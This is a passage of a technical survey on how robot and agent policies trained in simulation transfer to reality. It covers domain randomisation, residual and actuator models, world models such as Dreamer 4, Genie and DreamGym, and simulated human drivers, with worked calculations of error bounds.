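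OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known example. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a human-like hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row, without dropping it. The policy trained only in simulation, where its median score was 50. On the real hand, its median was 13. A policy trained without randomisation had a real median of 0. Randomising everything except the physical parameters gave 2, and removing the memory from the full method's policy gave 3.5. Each policy had only ten real attempts, and the full method's scores ranged from 1 to 50, so only the large differences are convincing.

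The policy also seems to have adapted rather than just become cautious. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from its memory, 80% of the time, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without it.

A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI automated the choice of ranges. Training began in one fixed version of the simulator, and a program widened each range whenever the policy did well at its edge. An ordinary solving algorithm chose the moves, and the network only had to carry them out. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the best policy solved a difficult scramble in 2 of 10 real attempts and got at least halfway in 6. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces.

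Randomisation has since become standard, and engineers combine it with other methods. Several experiments in this section use it, as did the box-pushing arm and the underwater vehicle.

### What the theory promises

Suppose reality is one of M simulators that all differ noticeably from each other, and a policy with memory trains on all of them equally often. Its loss is the gap between its real return and the best possible one. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten the 2021 paper's bound on this loss and find that it grows as

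M³ log(MH)

where H is the number of steps in an attempt. Part of this is the effort of working out which simulator one is in. A policy that did so and then acted optimally would lose an amount that grows as M² log(MH). The randomised policy maximises the average return, so its average loss is no larger than that. But no loss can be negative, so in the worst case the whole loss falls on a single simulator, which then loses M times the average. That simulator may be the real one.

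The bound hardly depends on the horizon, H, because the policy stops losing reward once it has identified its world. The simulation lemma's bound, by contrast, grows with H². (If some of the simulators are nearly alike, the bound for randomisation is √(M³H log(MH)), which grows faster with H but still more slowly than H itself.) The bound grows much faster with the number of simulators, M, and doubling M multiplies it by more than eight. Five settings with ten possible values each make 100,000 simulators, and with that many the bound guarantees nothing, even though randomisation often works.

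An obvious improvement is to stop treating all the simulators as equally likely. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits the distribution to recordings of the real machine before training starts. It looks for the distribution p over settings ξ that makes the recorded transitions most probable:

maximise the sum, over recorded (s, a, s′), of log( average over ξ drawn from p of P_ξ(s′ | s, a) )

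They prove that with enough data, p concentrates on the true settings if the candidates include those settings and the recordings distinguish them from the alternatives. Slow pushes of a box reveal only the product of its mass and its friction coefficient, so no number of pushes would be enough to determine either one. In that case, the fit converges to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. It would then make sense to hold the product fixed and keep randomising the mass.

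These theorems are about the distribution. Fickinger and colleagues don't prove that a policy trained on the fitted distribution loses less than one trained on uniform ranges. The evidence for that is experimental. They cite DROPO, a 2023 method that fits both the average and the spread of each setting, and that transferred better than uniform randomisation on standard tests. In the ideal case, where p shrinks to a single point, no randomisation is left and the method becomes ordinary system identification.

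### Why variety can't replace a missing mechanism

Suppose the real drag on a vehicle is 40v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second, while the simulator models it as cv and randomises c between 10 and 50. At half a metre per second the real drag is 10 newtons, which matches c = 20. At one metre per second it is 40 newtons, which matches c = 40. Both values are within the range, but c stays fixed during each simulated attempt, so a policy with memory learns to estimate c early and rely on that estimate. On the real vehicle, it will estimate c as 20 at low speed, then speed up and meet twice the drag that estimate predicts.

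The underwater vehicle trained on simplified drag may have failed for a similar reason. Fickinger and colleagues show that if Δ is the largest error left in the fitted simulator, measured in total variation, the policy can lose up to 2H²Δ in addition to its shortfall in training. (The printed theorem has 4H²Δ, but its proof gives 2H²Δ.) So when reality lies outside the family of simulators, the bound again grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. With Δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra loss can reach 20 out of a possible 100.

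A rough stand-in for a mechanism the simulator lacks can still help, though someone has to suspect that the mechanism exists. OpenAI's simulator didn't fully reproduce the hand's motors and tendons, so the researchers added random delays, slack in the joints and occasional shoves. When they trained without these, the median number of consecutive successful rotations on the real hand fell from 13 to 2.

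### Correcting the simulator from recordings

The simplest correction is system identification, in which engineers adjust the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the recordings. It needs few recordings when there are few parameters. But it can't change the form of the simulator's equations, so in the drag example it would find the best c, and the simulated drag would still be wrong at most speeds.

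A *residual model* can add what the equations lack:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction(s, a)

The correction is usually a small neural network or another flexible curve, fitted to the simulator's errors on real data. In the drag example with c = 20, it would learn to add nothing at half a metre per second and 20 newtons at one metre per second. If the recordings stop at 0.7 metres per second, the correction above that speed is a guess.

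The same idea works for a single component. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose joints have springs, friction and delays that are hard to model by hand. They recorded less than four minutes of real motion and trained a network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect motors. They put the network into an otherwise hand-written simulator and trained a running policy there. With that policy, the real robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record.

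Aljalbout and colleagues note that drones trained in simulation have outflown human champions. In *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation, then flew it around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They fitted one correction to the errors in the simulated motion and another to the errors in the drone's estimate of its position, added both to the simulator, and trained the policy further. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three champions. The corrections came from flights on the race course itself, which is ideal for a residual model. Neither these races nor ANYmal's runs show how well a correction works on a task that takes the machine somewhere new.

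### Correcting the simulator for the sake of the score

Recordings make a simulator more accurate, but its accuracy correlates only loosely with the quality of the policies trained in it. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant et al., 2025) therefore adjusts the simulator to raise the policy's real-world return directly. An inner loop trains the policy in the simulator. An outer loop then runs that policy in the real world, calculates which change to the simulator would have led to a better policy, and makes that change.

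The hard part is knowing how the policy would respond. Let φ be the policy's parameters, θ the simulator's, and G(φ, θ) the slope of the simulated return with respect to φ. Training stops where G = 0. If θ changes slightly, φ has to move to keep G at zero, so

dφ/dθ = −(∂G/∂φ)⁻¹ ∂G/∂θ

Multiplying this by the slope of the real return with respect to φ, measured in the real runs, shows how the real return changes with the simulator's settings.

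For example, a drone's policy might be a single number, the thrust u it uses to hover. Let the simulated return be −(u − mg)², where m is the simulated mass and g the strength of gravity. Then G = −2(u − mg), training stops at u = mg, and the formula gives du/dm = g. Suppose the real motors deliver only 90% of the commanded thrust, and the simulator leaves this out. The outer loop will raise m until it is 11% above the drone's true mass, because that produces the command the real drone needs to hover. But if a 10-gram payload is added to both the real and simulated drones, the retrained policy will command too little thrust, because lifting the real payload takes as much extra command as lifting 11 grams would in the simulator.

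Anand and colleagues saw something like this with a simulated quadcopter. They initially set its mass in the simulator to half the true value of 33 grams, and the method settled on a mass that was still wrong but gave nearly optimal control. The "real world" in that test, and in their two smaller ones, was another simulation. Training the policy directly on data from the "real" quadcopter also narrowed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting the simulator is better. They argue for adjusting the simulator because it may have only a few adjustable parameters, while a policy network has very many. The method finds only a local optimum, and it fails if no setting of the simulator's parameters leads to a good policy.

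### Keeping to what the simulator gets right

An engineer can also leave the simulator unchanged and avoid the behaviour it gets wrong. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, did this with evolutionary search, which randomly varies a population of controllers and keeps the best. They scored each controller on its simulated performance and its predicted *transferability*, meaning how closely its real behaviour would match its simulated behaviour. Occasionally they ran one controller on the robot, measured the mismatch, and used the measurements so far to predict the mismatch for controllers they hadn't tried on the robot.

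Both scores are necessary because a controller that keeps the robot still would transfer perfectly without doing the task. The search looks for controllers that no other controller beats on both scores. It found good controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker, using about ten real-world trials per robot.

Koos, Cully and Mouret then used the method for damage recovery in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013). Their six-legged robot had a simulator of its intact body. When a leg broke, the simulator's predictions became wrong for every gait that used that leg. The robot didn't need to diagnose the damage. After 25 real trials, which took about 20 minutes including computation, it found a gait that relied on the legs that still behaved as simulated.

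These numbers are tiny for robot learning. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, describe a grasping system that needed about 800,000 real grasps, which up to 14 robot arms collected over two months. They argue that every method that learns from a handful of trials relies on prior knowledge, a model that takes little compute and is fitted during learning, or both. The transferability approach uses both, since it starts from a simulator and fits a model to predict the mismatch.

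Prior knowledge can also go into the policy. The same survey mentions a robot that learned to get hold of a ball in 672 trials, using a hand-designed policy with only four parameters. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that such a policy is of little use for any other task, and that nobody can tell how much better a less restricted one would have been. The transferability approach has a similar weakness. If every good way to do the task depends on physics that the simulator gets wrong, as wiping a surface depends on friction, the search will settle for a poor solution that transfers. Its predictions also depend on similar controllers having similar mismatches between simulation and reality, which is easier to arrange for a gait with a couple of dozen parameters than for a large neural network.

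### Training on simulated and real data together

When some real data exists, a policy can train on it alongside the simulated data. The gains can be large, as they were in the conveyor belt task. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* reports an average improvement of 38% on tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. Neither result shows how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced. Measuring that would require training a policy on real demonstrations alone and adding more until it succeeded as often as the policy trained on both.

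A toy calculation suggests what the answer depends on. Suppose we want to know how far a box slides after a certain push. Each real push gives a measurement with a random error of standard deviation σ, so the average of n pushes has a squared error of σ²/n. The simulator can run for as long as we like, so it has no random error, but it is off by a fixed amount b. If we give the real average a weight of w and the simulated answer a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

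w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²b²

The best weight is w = n/(n + σ²/b²), and it brings the error down to

σ²/(n + σ²/b²)

This is the error we would get from n + σ²/b² real pushes and no simulator, so the simulator is worth σ²/b² real pushes, however many times we run it. If σ is 1 cm and b is 0.1 cm, it is worth 100. Using the simulator with 10 real pushes then gives the same error as 110 real pushes alone, but adding it to 1,000 real pushes reduces the error only slightly. Halving the simulator's error makes it worth 400 real pushes.

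Policies are more complicated than averages, but Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in their block-pushing experiments. Adding simulated demonstrations helped most when there were few real ones, and the benefit levelled off as the simulated data grew. Collecting more real data raised the plateau. No mixing ratio suits every project, because in the calculation the best weight on the real data rises from 9% with 10 real pushes to 91% with 1,000. In practice nobody knows b, so engineers have to find the ratio by testing policies on the robot. A badly chosen ratio can do harm, because a fixed weight on a biased simulator leaves an error that no amount of real data will remove.

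### Learning to explore in simulation

The methods described so far use the simulator to train a policy that already works, or nearly works, on the real robot. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead train a set of exploratory policies in simulation, run them on the real robot, and learn the task from the resulting data. Exploring can take less precision than doing the task. For example, a robot has to move precisely to hammer in a nail, but it can find out how the nail responds by hitting it imprecisely.

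The paper's central example is a combination lock. At each of H steps, the robot chooses between two actions, one that keeps it on a path and one that takes it off for good. The simulator is accurate except about what happens at the end of the path. In simulation, reaching the end earns too little reward to be worthwhile, so the best simulated policy leaves the path immediately. In reality, the end holds the largest reward. A robot that acts at random has to choose correctly H − 1 times in a row to discover this, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average when H = 20. Starting from the best simulated policy takes even longer, because that policy steers away from the path. A policy trained in simulation to reach as many different places as possible goes straight to the end.

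The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most ε_sim in total variation, with the same states, actions and rewards as in reality. It also assumes that d numerical features of each state and action determine the transition probabilities in a simple linear way, that some simulated policy can reach every direction in the space of features, and that the learner's functions are rich enough to represent the values it has to compute. If

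ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³)

where A is the number of actions and λ measures how easily the features can be reached, then the robot can get as close to the best real policy as it likes. The number of real attempts grows as a power of H and of the desired accuracy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that there are cases where transferring the simulated policy and adding random actions takes a number that grows as 2^H.

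This is an exponential improvement, but the condition is extremely strict. Because of how the theorem scales the features, λ can't exceed 1/d. With 10 steps, 10 features and 4 actions, the simulator may be wrong by at most about 1 part in 4 million. By the simulation lemma, a policy transferred directly from any simulator that meets the condition already loses less than 0.1% of the largest possible return, given at least two features and two actions. The theorem is about removing the remaining loss, which matters mainly when the reward is rare and small. Its bound on the number of attempts grows as H¹⁶, so doubling the horizon H multiplies the bound by 65,536. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary.

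Their experiments involve much larger errors and are better evidence that the method is useful. A robot arm had to push a 75 mm wide puck from the middle of a surface to its edge. They trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million simulated steps, with randomised friction and noisy observations. A second network guessed which of the 15 was acting, and each policy was rewarded for being easy to recognise, which made the policies behave differently. The policies also earned some of the ordinary reward for the task, which kept them near the puck.

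A policy trained in the same simulator to do the task itself failed on the real arm, despite the randomisation. It still failed in all six runs after further training on the real arm with data it collected itself. The arm learned the task in all six runs that used data from the exploratory policies instead. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The exploratory policies were better at hitting the puck, so their data gave the learner something to learn from.

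In one of their simulated tests, a robot earned a reward only for touching a hanging ball with a chopstick. The directly transferred policy never touched the ball, so it never learned. The exploratory policies missed too, but with some random movement added they occasionally hit it, which was enough for the robot to learn.

The approach fails if the simulator is so wrong that even the explorers never reach anything informative. It also requires letting a robot deliberately try actions with uncertain outcomes, which is acceptable when the robot is moving a puck but unsafe when it is a drone flying near people.

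| Method | Real data needed | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation with uniform ranges | None for training, though measurements help to set the ranges | Mechanisms missing from every version of the simulator |
| Randomisation fitted to data | Recordings of the real machine | Missing mechanisms, and settings the recordings don't reveal |
| System identification | Recordings, often brief | Wrong equations |
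| Learned actuator or residual model | A few minutes of recordings in the best cases | Speeds and situations outside the recordings |
| Adjusting the simulator for real return | Repeated real runs during training | A simulator with no setting that leads to a good policy |
| Transferability | About 10 to 25 robot trials | Tasks where every good solution relies on badly simulated physics |
| Joint training | Real demonstrations, 100 in the conveyor-belt experiment | The simulator's bias, which limits how much real data it can replace |
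| Learning to explore in simulation | Enough real practice to learn the task | Places the explorers never reach, and damage done while exploring |

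## Simulators learned from data

A residual model corrects existing equations, but there may be no usable equations for a website or a complicated video game. Engineers can then train a model on recordings to serve as the whole simulator. This is called a world model.

### Training a world model

The simplest world model is a table of counts. Luo and colleagues give the formula:

M̂(s′ | s, a) = (times that a in s led to s′) / (times that anyone tried a in s)

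If the recordings contain 50 hard pushes from one spot and the box fell off the table after 2 of them, the model gives a fall a probability of 4%. If they contain no hard pushes from that spot, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the model treats all outcomes as equally likely.

Tables don't work for positions that vary continuously, so a neural network takes over. One way to train it is to minimise its average squared error:

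average over recorded (s, a, s′) of ‖ s′ − M(s, a) ‖²

Training a network to minimize squared error works badly when the outcome is random. If a push leaves a box on the table half the time and on the floor the other half, the prediction with the smallest squared error puts the box in mid-air. Many researchers therefore train the network to output probabilities, and to give a high probability to what happened.

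Predicting every pixel of a video takes a lot of computation, so many world models compress each frame first. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system with two networks. The first compresses each frame into a set of numbers from which it can redraw the frame. The second predicts the next set from the earlier ones and the player's actions.

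Accuracy alone can be a poor target when little changes from one step to the next. In a computer network, most machines stay the same at each step, so a model can score well by always predicting no change. In *CyberWorld*, a study of network defence, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave errors about items that had changed five times the weight of other errors. They also gave extra weight to the rare steps with large rewards.

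Once the model works, the policy practises in it as it would in any other simulator. The model predicts the next state and reward at each step, and a sequence of these steps is called a *rollout*.

### How errors compound

Suppose each simulated step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, such as an object vanishing. The probability that a rollout of n steps has no serious errors is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

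Assuming that a learned simulator's errors are independent is optimistic. After the first error, the model predicts from its own faulty output, which may be unlike anything in its training data, so further errors become more likely.

Small errors can grow or fade. Suppose each prediction misplaces the box by ε, and each later step multiplies the existing error by K. After n steps the total error is at most

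ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.5 mm and 50 steps, the error is at most 5 mm if K = 0.9, 25 mm if K = 1 and 58 cm if K = 1.1. Luo and colleagues describe methods that limit K during training. This limit can make the simulator inaccurate in cases where small differences really do grow, as they do for a box at the edge of the table.

### Short rollouts, real starting points and ensembles

The most common way to limit the buildup of errors in a learned simulator is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a recorded state. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) uses this method. If the simulator has a 1% chance of error at each step, ten rollouts of 10 steps give as much practice as one rollout of 100 steps, but each short rollout has about a 90% chance of containing no errors.

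A short rollout ends before many of the consequences arrive, so a second network estimates the return from the last state onwards. This estimate can make up most of the total return. Masukawa and colleagues used rollouts of 15 steps with a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps. If every step earned the same reward, 96% of the return would come after the rollout ended. The second network is also trained inside the model, so the model's errors can affect its estimate.

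A model can also predict many steps at once from a planned sequence of actions, so that it doesn't have to use its own predictions as inputs. But Luo and colleagues point out that many steps are harder to predict than one, so its errors may be larger. Hafner and colleagues predicted one frame at a time and added a little noise to the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

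Ensembles help to show where a model is unreliable. Engineers train several networks on the same recordings. The networks usually agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues used an ensemble to estimate the model's uncertainty u and trained the policy on a reduced reward:

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

When an agent trains in a learned model, its reward can be reduced where the model's estimated error is high. If the estimate is never smaller than the model's true error, a policy's return under the reduced reward is provably no higher than its real return. But an estimate based on how much several networks disagree can be too small, because networks that learned from the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

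### Diamonds from recorded play

In the video game Minecraft, players dig up materials and turn them into tools in a randomly generated world. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that every agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps. Those agents practised in their world models but kept collecting new data by playing the real game for about 1,400 hours.

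Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. First the world model learned to predict the video. Then the policy learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, while the world model learned to predict each task's reward. Finally the policy practised inside the world model, in rollouts that began at recorded moments. A penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitating policy.

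Hafner and colleagues then tested the policy in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour attempts, with a fixed list of prompts telling it which item to get next. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts after learning by imitation alone. Practising in the learned simulator had raised the Dreamer 4 policy's success rates and made it faster, with the largest gains at the hardest milestones. So the simulator was accurate enough to improve a policy for the real game, though the policy still rarely found a diamond.

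The model is also far from a complete copy of Minecraft. It receives only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. The policy could probably manage a 20-minute task anyway because the prompts and rewards divided the task into shorter ones.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several learned copies of the game. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built.

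### Worlds generated from a prompt

While Dreamer 4 imitates a single game, Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a written description that a user or an AI agent can explore. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Genie 3 as its first world model to allow interaction in real time. It produces 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reports that Genie 3's visual memory lasts about a minute and that Google acknowledges small inaccuracies quickly build up. The model also simulates several agents at once and the geography of real places poorly.

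Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says that other models from the company's Gemini family help keep the simulation coherent. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, the company admits that details and objects can drift in longer simulations and that continuous interaction lasts only a few minutes. The company also says that collisions and aerodynamics have improved, but a convincing video is weak evidence that the simulated forces are accurate.

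The reported results with agents come from inside the generated worlds. SIMA, a game-playing agent, found its way to particular objects in warehouses generated by Genie 3. With Genie 4, another Gemini model broke tasks into steps for a simulated robot. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes this as a way to rehearse tasks before trying them in the real world. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid played draughts. Neither result shows that the skills transfer to the real world. For SIMA, it is unclear how transfer would be tested, because a warehouse generated from a prompt doesn't imitate any particular warehouse.

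Hafner and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, are sceptical of training AI in models like Genie 3. They note that Genie 3 offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and that such models still get the precise physics of handling objects wrong.

### Websites simulated by a language model

For an agent that works with text, the simulator can be a language model. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DreamGym. When the agent clicks a button, the simulator reasons in writing about what the click would do, then describes the next page. The description lists only the elements that matter and leaves out the page's code and layout. The simulator also decides whether the agent has completed the task. If the agent sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails, the simulator invents harder versions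 of it.

The simulator is a fairly small language model trained on recorded attempts, to which a stronger model added explanations of each step. To keep its predictions factual, it looks up similar steps from earlier attempts before it makes them.

Chen and colleagues tested the agents in the benchmarks that DreamGym imitates: WebShop, a mock online shop; ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks; and a version of WebArena, which hosts working copies of websites. These are the success rates, averaged over three agents and two learning algorithms:

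| Where the agent practised | New steps in the benchmark | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| In DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| In DreamGym, then in the benchmark | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where 5,000 real steps after simulated practice gave better average results than 80,000 real steps alone. On WebShop, DreamGym without any real practice did nearly as well as the benchmark. On ALFWorld it did worse in all six comparisons, although Chen and colleagues call those results equal too.

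The DreamGym paper claims success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its detailed results range from 9.1% to 14.5%. DreamGym's advantage there is partly due to the difficulty of training on WebArena itself. The team could run only four sessions at once and had to reset the websites by hand, and the benchmark scored some attempts incorrectly.

The zero in the table excludes the recordings used to train the simulator. For WebArena, these were 4,800 recorded attempts, many of them by the best agents on its public leaderboard. At about ten steps each, they contain about 48,000 real steps. Collecting them took little work because most already existed, but a company that wanted to simulate its own new software would have to make its own recordings.

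Chen and colleagues also prove that the agent improves in reality if its simulated gain exceeds two penalties, one for how far the policy changes and one for the simulator's errors. They conclude that a simulator needs accurate rewards and plausible transitions but not an exact copy of the environment. The theorem is stricter than this conclusion because it measures transition errors by total variation, which counts a wrong price in full even if no agent would ever click on the product. Their experiments support the conclusion better than the theorem does, because a rough text version of a website was enough to train on.

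### A network defender with an error bound

Masukawa and colleagues' CyberWorld, from September 2026, trains a policy to protect a computer network by setting up decoy machines. Their theorem splits the simulator's error in two. One part, ε_mech, is the error about how the network responds to what the attacker and defender do. The other, ε_strat, is the error about what the attacker will do. For any policy, the gap between its real value V and its simulated value V̂ satisfies

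|V − V̂| ≤ 2γR(ε_mech + ε_strat)/(1−γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty. This is the simulation lemma with the error divided into two sources. The division is useful because protocols and software stay the same when a new attacker arrives, so in principle only ε_strat has to be learned again.

The bound is a weak guarantee. In the paper's setting, R is 5,000 and γ is 0.997, so two values can differ by at most 2R/(1−γ), or about 3.3 million. The bound drops below that only if the two errors add up to less than 0.3%. Masukawa and colleagues didn't measure either error, and they state that the theorem describes an idealised model with two separate parts, whereas their network learns everything together.

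The policies were tested in CyberWheel, the simulator that the world model imitates. Because CyberWheel is a simulator with scripted attackers, the results don't show how the policies would do on a real network. On a network of 15 machines, the version that used a map of the connections beat a simple fixed defence after about 3,600 to 15,750 steps, depending on the attacker. PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no world model, took 2.3 to 3.1 million steps to beat it or never did.

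The world model accounts for only part of this difference. When Masukawa and colleagues gave PPO the same map and the same way of processing it, PPO first beat the fixed defence after about 4,000 to 26,000 steps. This improved PPO soon lost its lead by placing too many decoys, whereas the world model was more stable. With 100 machines, however, the map-based world model beat the fixed defence in only 4 of 12 runs.

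### Patterns or laws

A model can predict recordings well without having learned the rules that produced them. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training video models on simple simulated objects moving and colliding under the laws of mechanics. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range, but errors were about ten times as large or more outside it. Bigger models and more data hardly reduced those errors.

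The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the most similar training example. A model trained only on slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between the two speeds, tended to make a medium-speed ball slow or fast. When all the balls in training were one colour and all the squares another, a model given an object with the colours swapped changed the object's shape to match its colour.

Models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos of new combinations that were physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. So a model trained on varied data can learn to recombine what it has seen, even if it doesn't learn the underlying law.

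In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. The law that best fitted its predicted forces looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

A model like this may be adequate for predicting familiar orbits, but it becomes unreliable when a policy does something unfamiliar. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, yet the street maps implied by their answers contained impossible roads, and many more routes failed when the models were forced to take detours. Models trained on random routes had more accurate maps,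 probably because random routes include turns that sensible drivers avoid.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of a learned weather model on real storms. The researchers trained the model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then had it forecast Category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. This error is dangerous because the forecast still looks like an ordinary storm.

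When strong cyclones were missing from the training data for only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned how they behave from other oceans. But it couldn't work out from weak storms alone what a strong one would do. A conventional weather simulation can at least attempt this by solving the equations of motion.

### Where the recordings run out

A learned simulator is most reliable for actions that its data covers well, and training moves the policy away from those actions. Suppose the recordings contain 9,900 gentle pushes and 100 hard pushes near the edge of the table, and the true chance of knocking the box off is 3% for both kinds. The model can estimate this risk with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points for gentle pushes, but 1.7 points for hard ones. If hard pushes also reach the goal faster, the improved policy will use them almost every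 time and so rely on the less precise estimate.

There is also about a 5% chance that none of the 100 hard pushes knocked the box off. A table of counts would then give hard pushes a zero chance of knocking it off, and nothing in training would teach the AI to avoid them. If the data included no hard pushes, the table would at least give every outcome the same probability, whereas a neural network may make a confident prediction based on gentle pushes.

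A simulator can learn the effects of actions in one setting and apply them in others it has seen only on video. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three of Minecraft's dimensions but gave it the players' actions for only one. In the other two, it achieved 76% of the accuracy gain that a full set of action labels provides by one measure of image similarity, and 80% by another. A model trained without video of those two dimensions predicted them poorly.

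The three training systems deal with the limit in different ways. Dreamer 4's penalty keeps the policy close to what the recorded players did, which makes the simulator more trustworthy but restricts how far the policy can improve on them. DreamGym adds its own simulated attempts to the examples it looks up. This keeps the examples relevant to the current policy but can't correct the simulator's errors about the website, which may be part of why the 5,000 real steps help. CyberWorld runs its latest policy in the environment after every round of practice and retrains the model on the result. This is the most direct solution, but it brings back the real trial and error that a simulator is meant to reduce.

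## Simulating people

Recordings of people leave out much of what decides their behaviour. A motorway camera shows that a driver slowed down and another car merged in front of her, but not whether she saw the car and made room for it or was slowing down for her exit anyway. A simulator needs that information to predict what she would have done if the other car had pushed in a second earlier.

Recordings can also mislead because people choose when to act. Suppose the driver behind made room in 990 of 1,000 recorded merges. A model fitted to these recordings will predict that drivers make room 99% of the time. But most people merge only once they see the driver behind letting them in. If only 80% of drivers would make room for a car that didn't wait, a policy that learns to merge without waiting will be refused room in 1% of its merges in the simulator and 20% on the road.

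Unlike boxes, people also react to the policy. The easiest way to put human drivers in a simulator is to replay their recorded movements, but a replayed driver will hit the back of a car that brakes where the original car didn't. A driver model that reacts avoids this, but it has to accurately predict reactions to behaviour that nobody has recorded, because the policy is new. People's reactions can also change over time. For example, pedestrians who learn that a robot taxi always stops may start to step out in front of it.

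### Lifelike models and useful ones

Engineers choosing among imperfect models of people usually pick the one whose behaviour looks most like the recordings. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026), Jiang, Kulic and colleagues tested whether the most lifelike models also produce the best robot policies for highway driving and for handing over an object.

The driving data, called highD, came from drones that filmed about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Jiang and colleagues used 40 of the 60 recordings to build eight models of human drivers. Three are standard traffic formulas that set a car's speed from the distance to the car in front and that car's speed, with a separate rule for changing lanes. Three are neural networks trained to copy the recorded drivers. The other two accelerate and steer at random.

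They then compared how the simulated and real cars drove. The last column below shows the mismatch in speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front, and speed relative to that car. Zero would be a perfect match.

| Driver model | Type | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Average feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Formula | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | Formula | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
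| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Formula | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| MLP | Simple network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| MDN | Network that outputs probabilities | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Attention | Network that also uses recent history | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Unif | Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Unif-W | Random, with wider steering | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

This measure compares how often each speed and gap occurs, so a model can score well even if it never avoids a collision. Drivers who steer at random and nearly always crash score as more human than the formulas, which almost never crash.

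For the handover task, the researchers used recordings of 13 pairs of people passing a baton. They excluded one pair because a participant was left-handed, and built six models of the giver's hand from six of the remaining pairs. Some models react to the receiver's hand, while others follow a path fixed in advance. The simulation treats each hand as a point, and the robot succeeds if its hand gets within 20 cm of the giver's.

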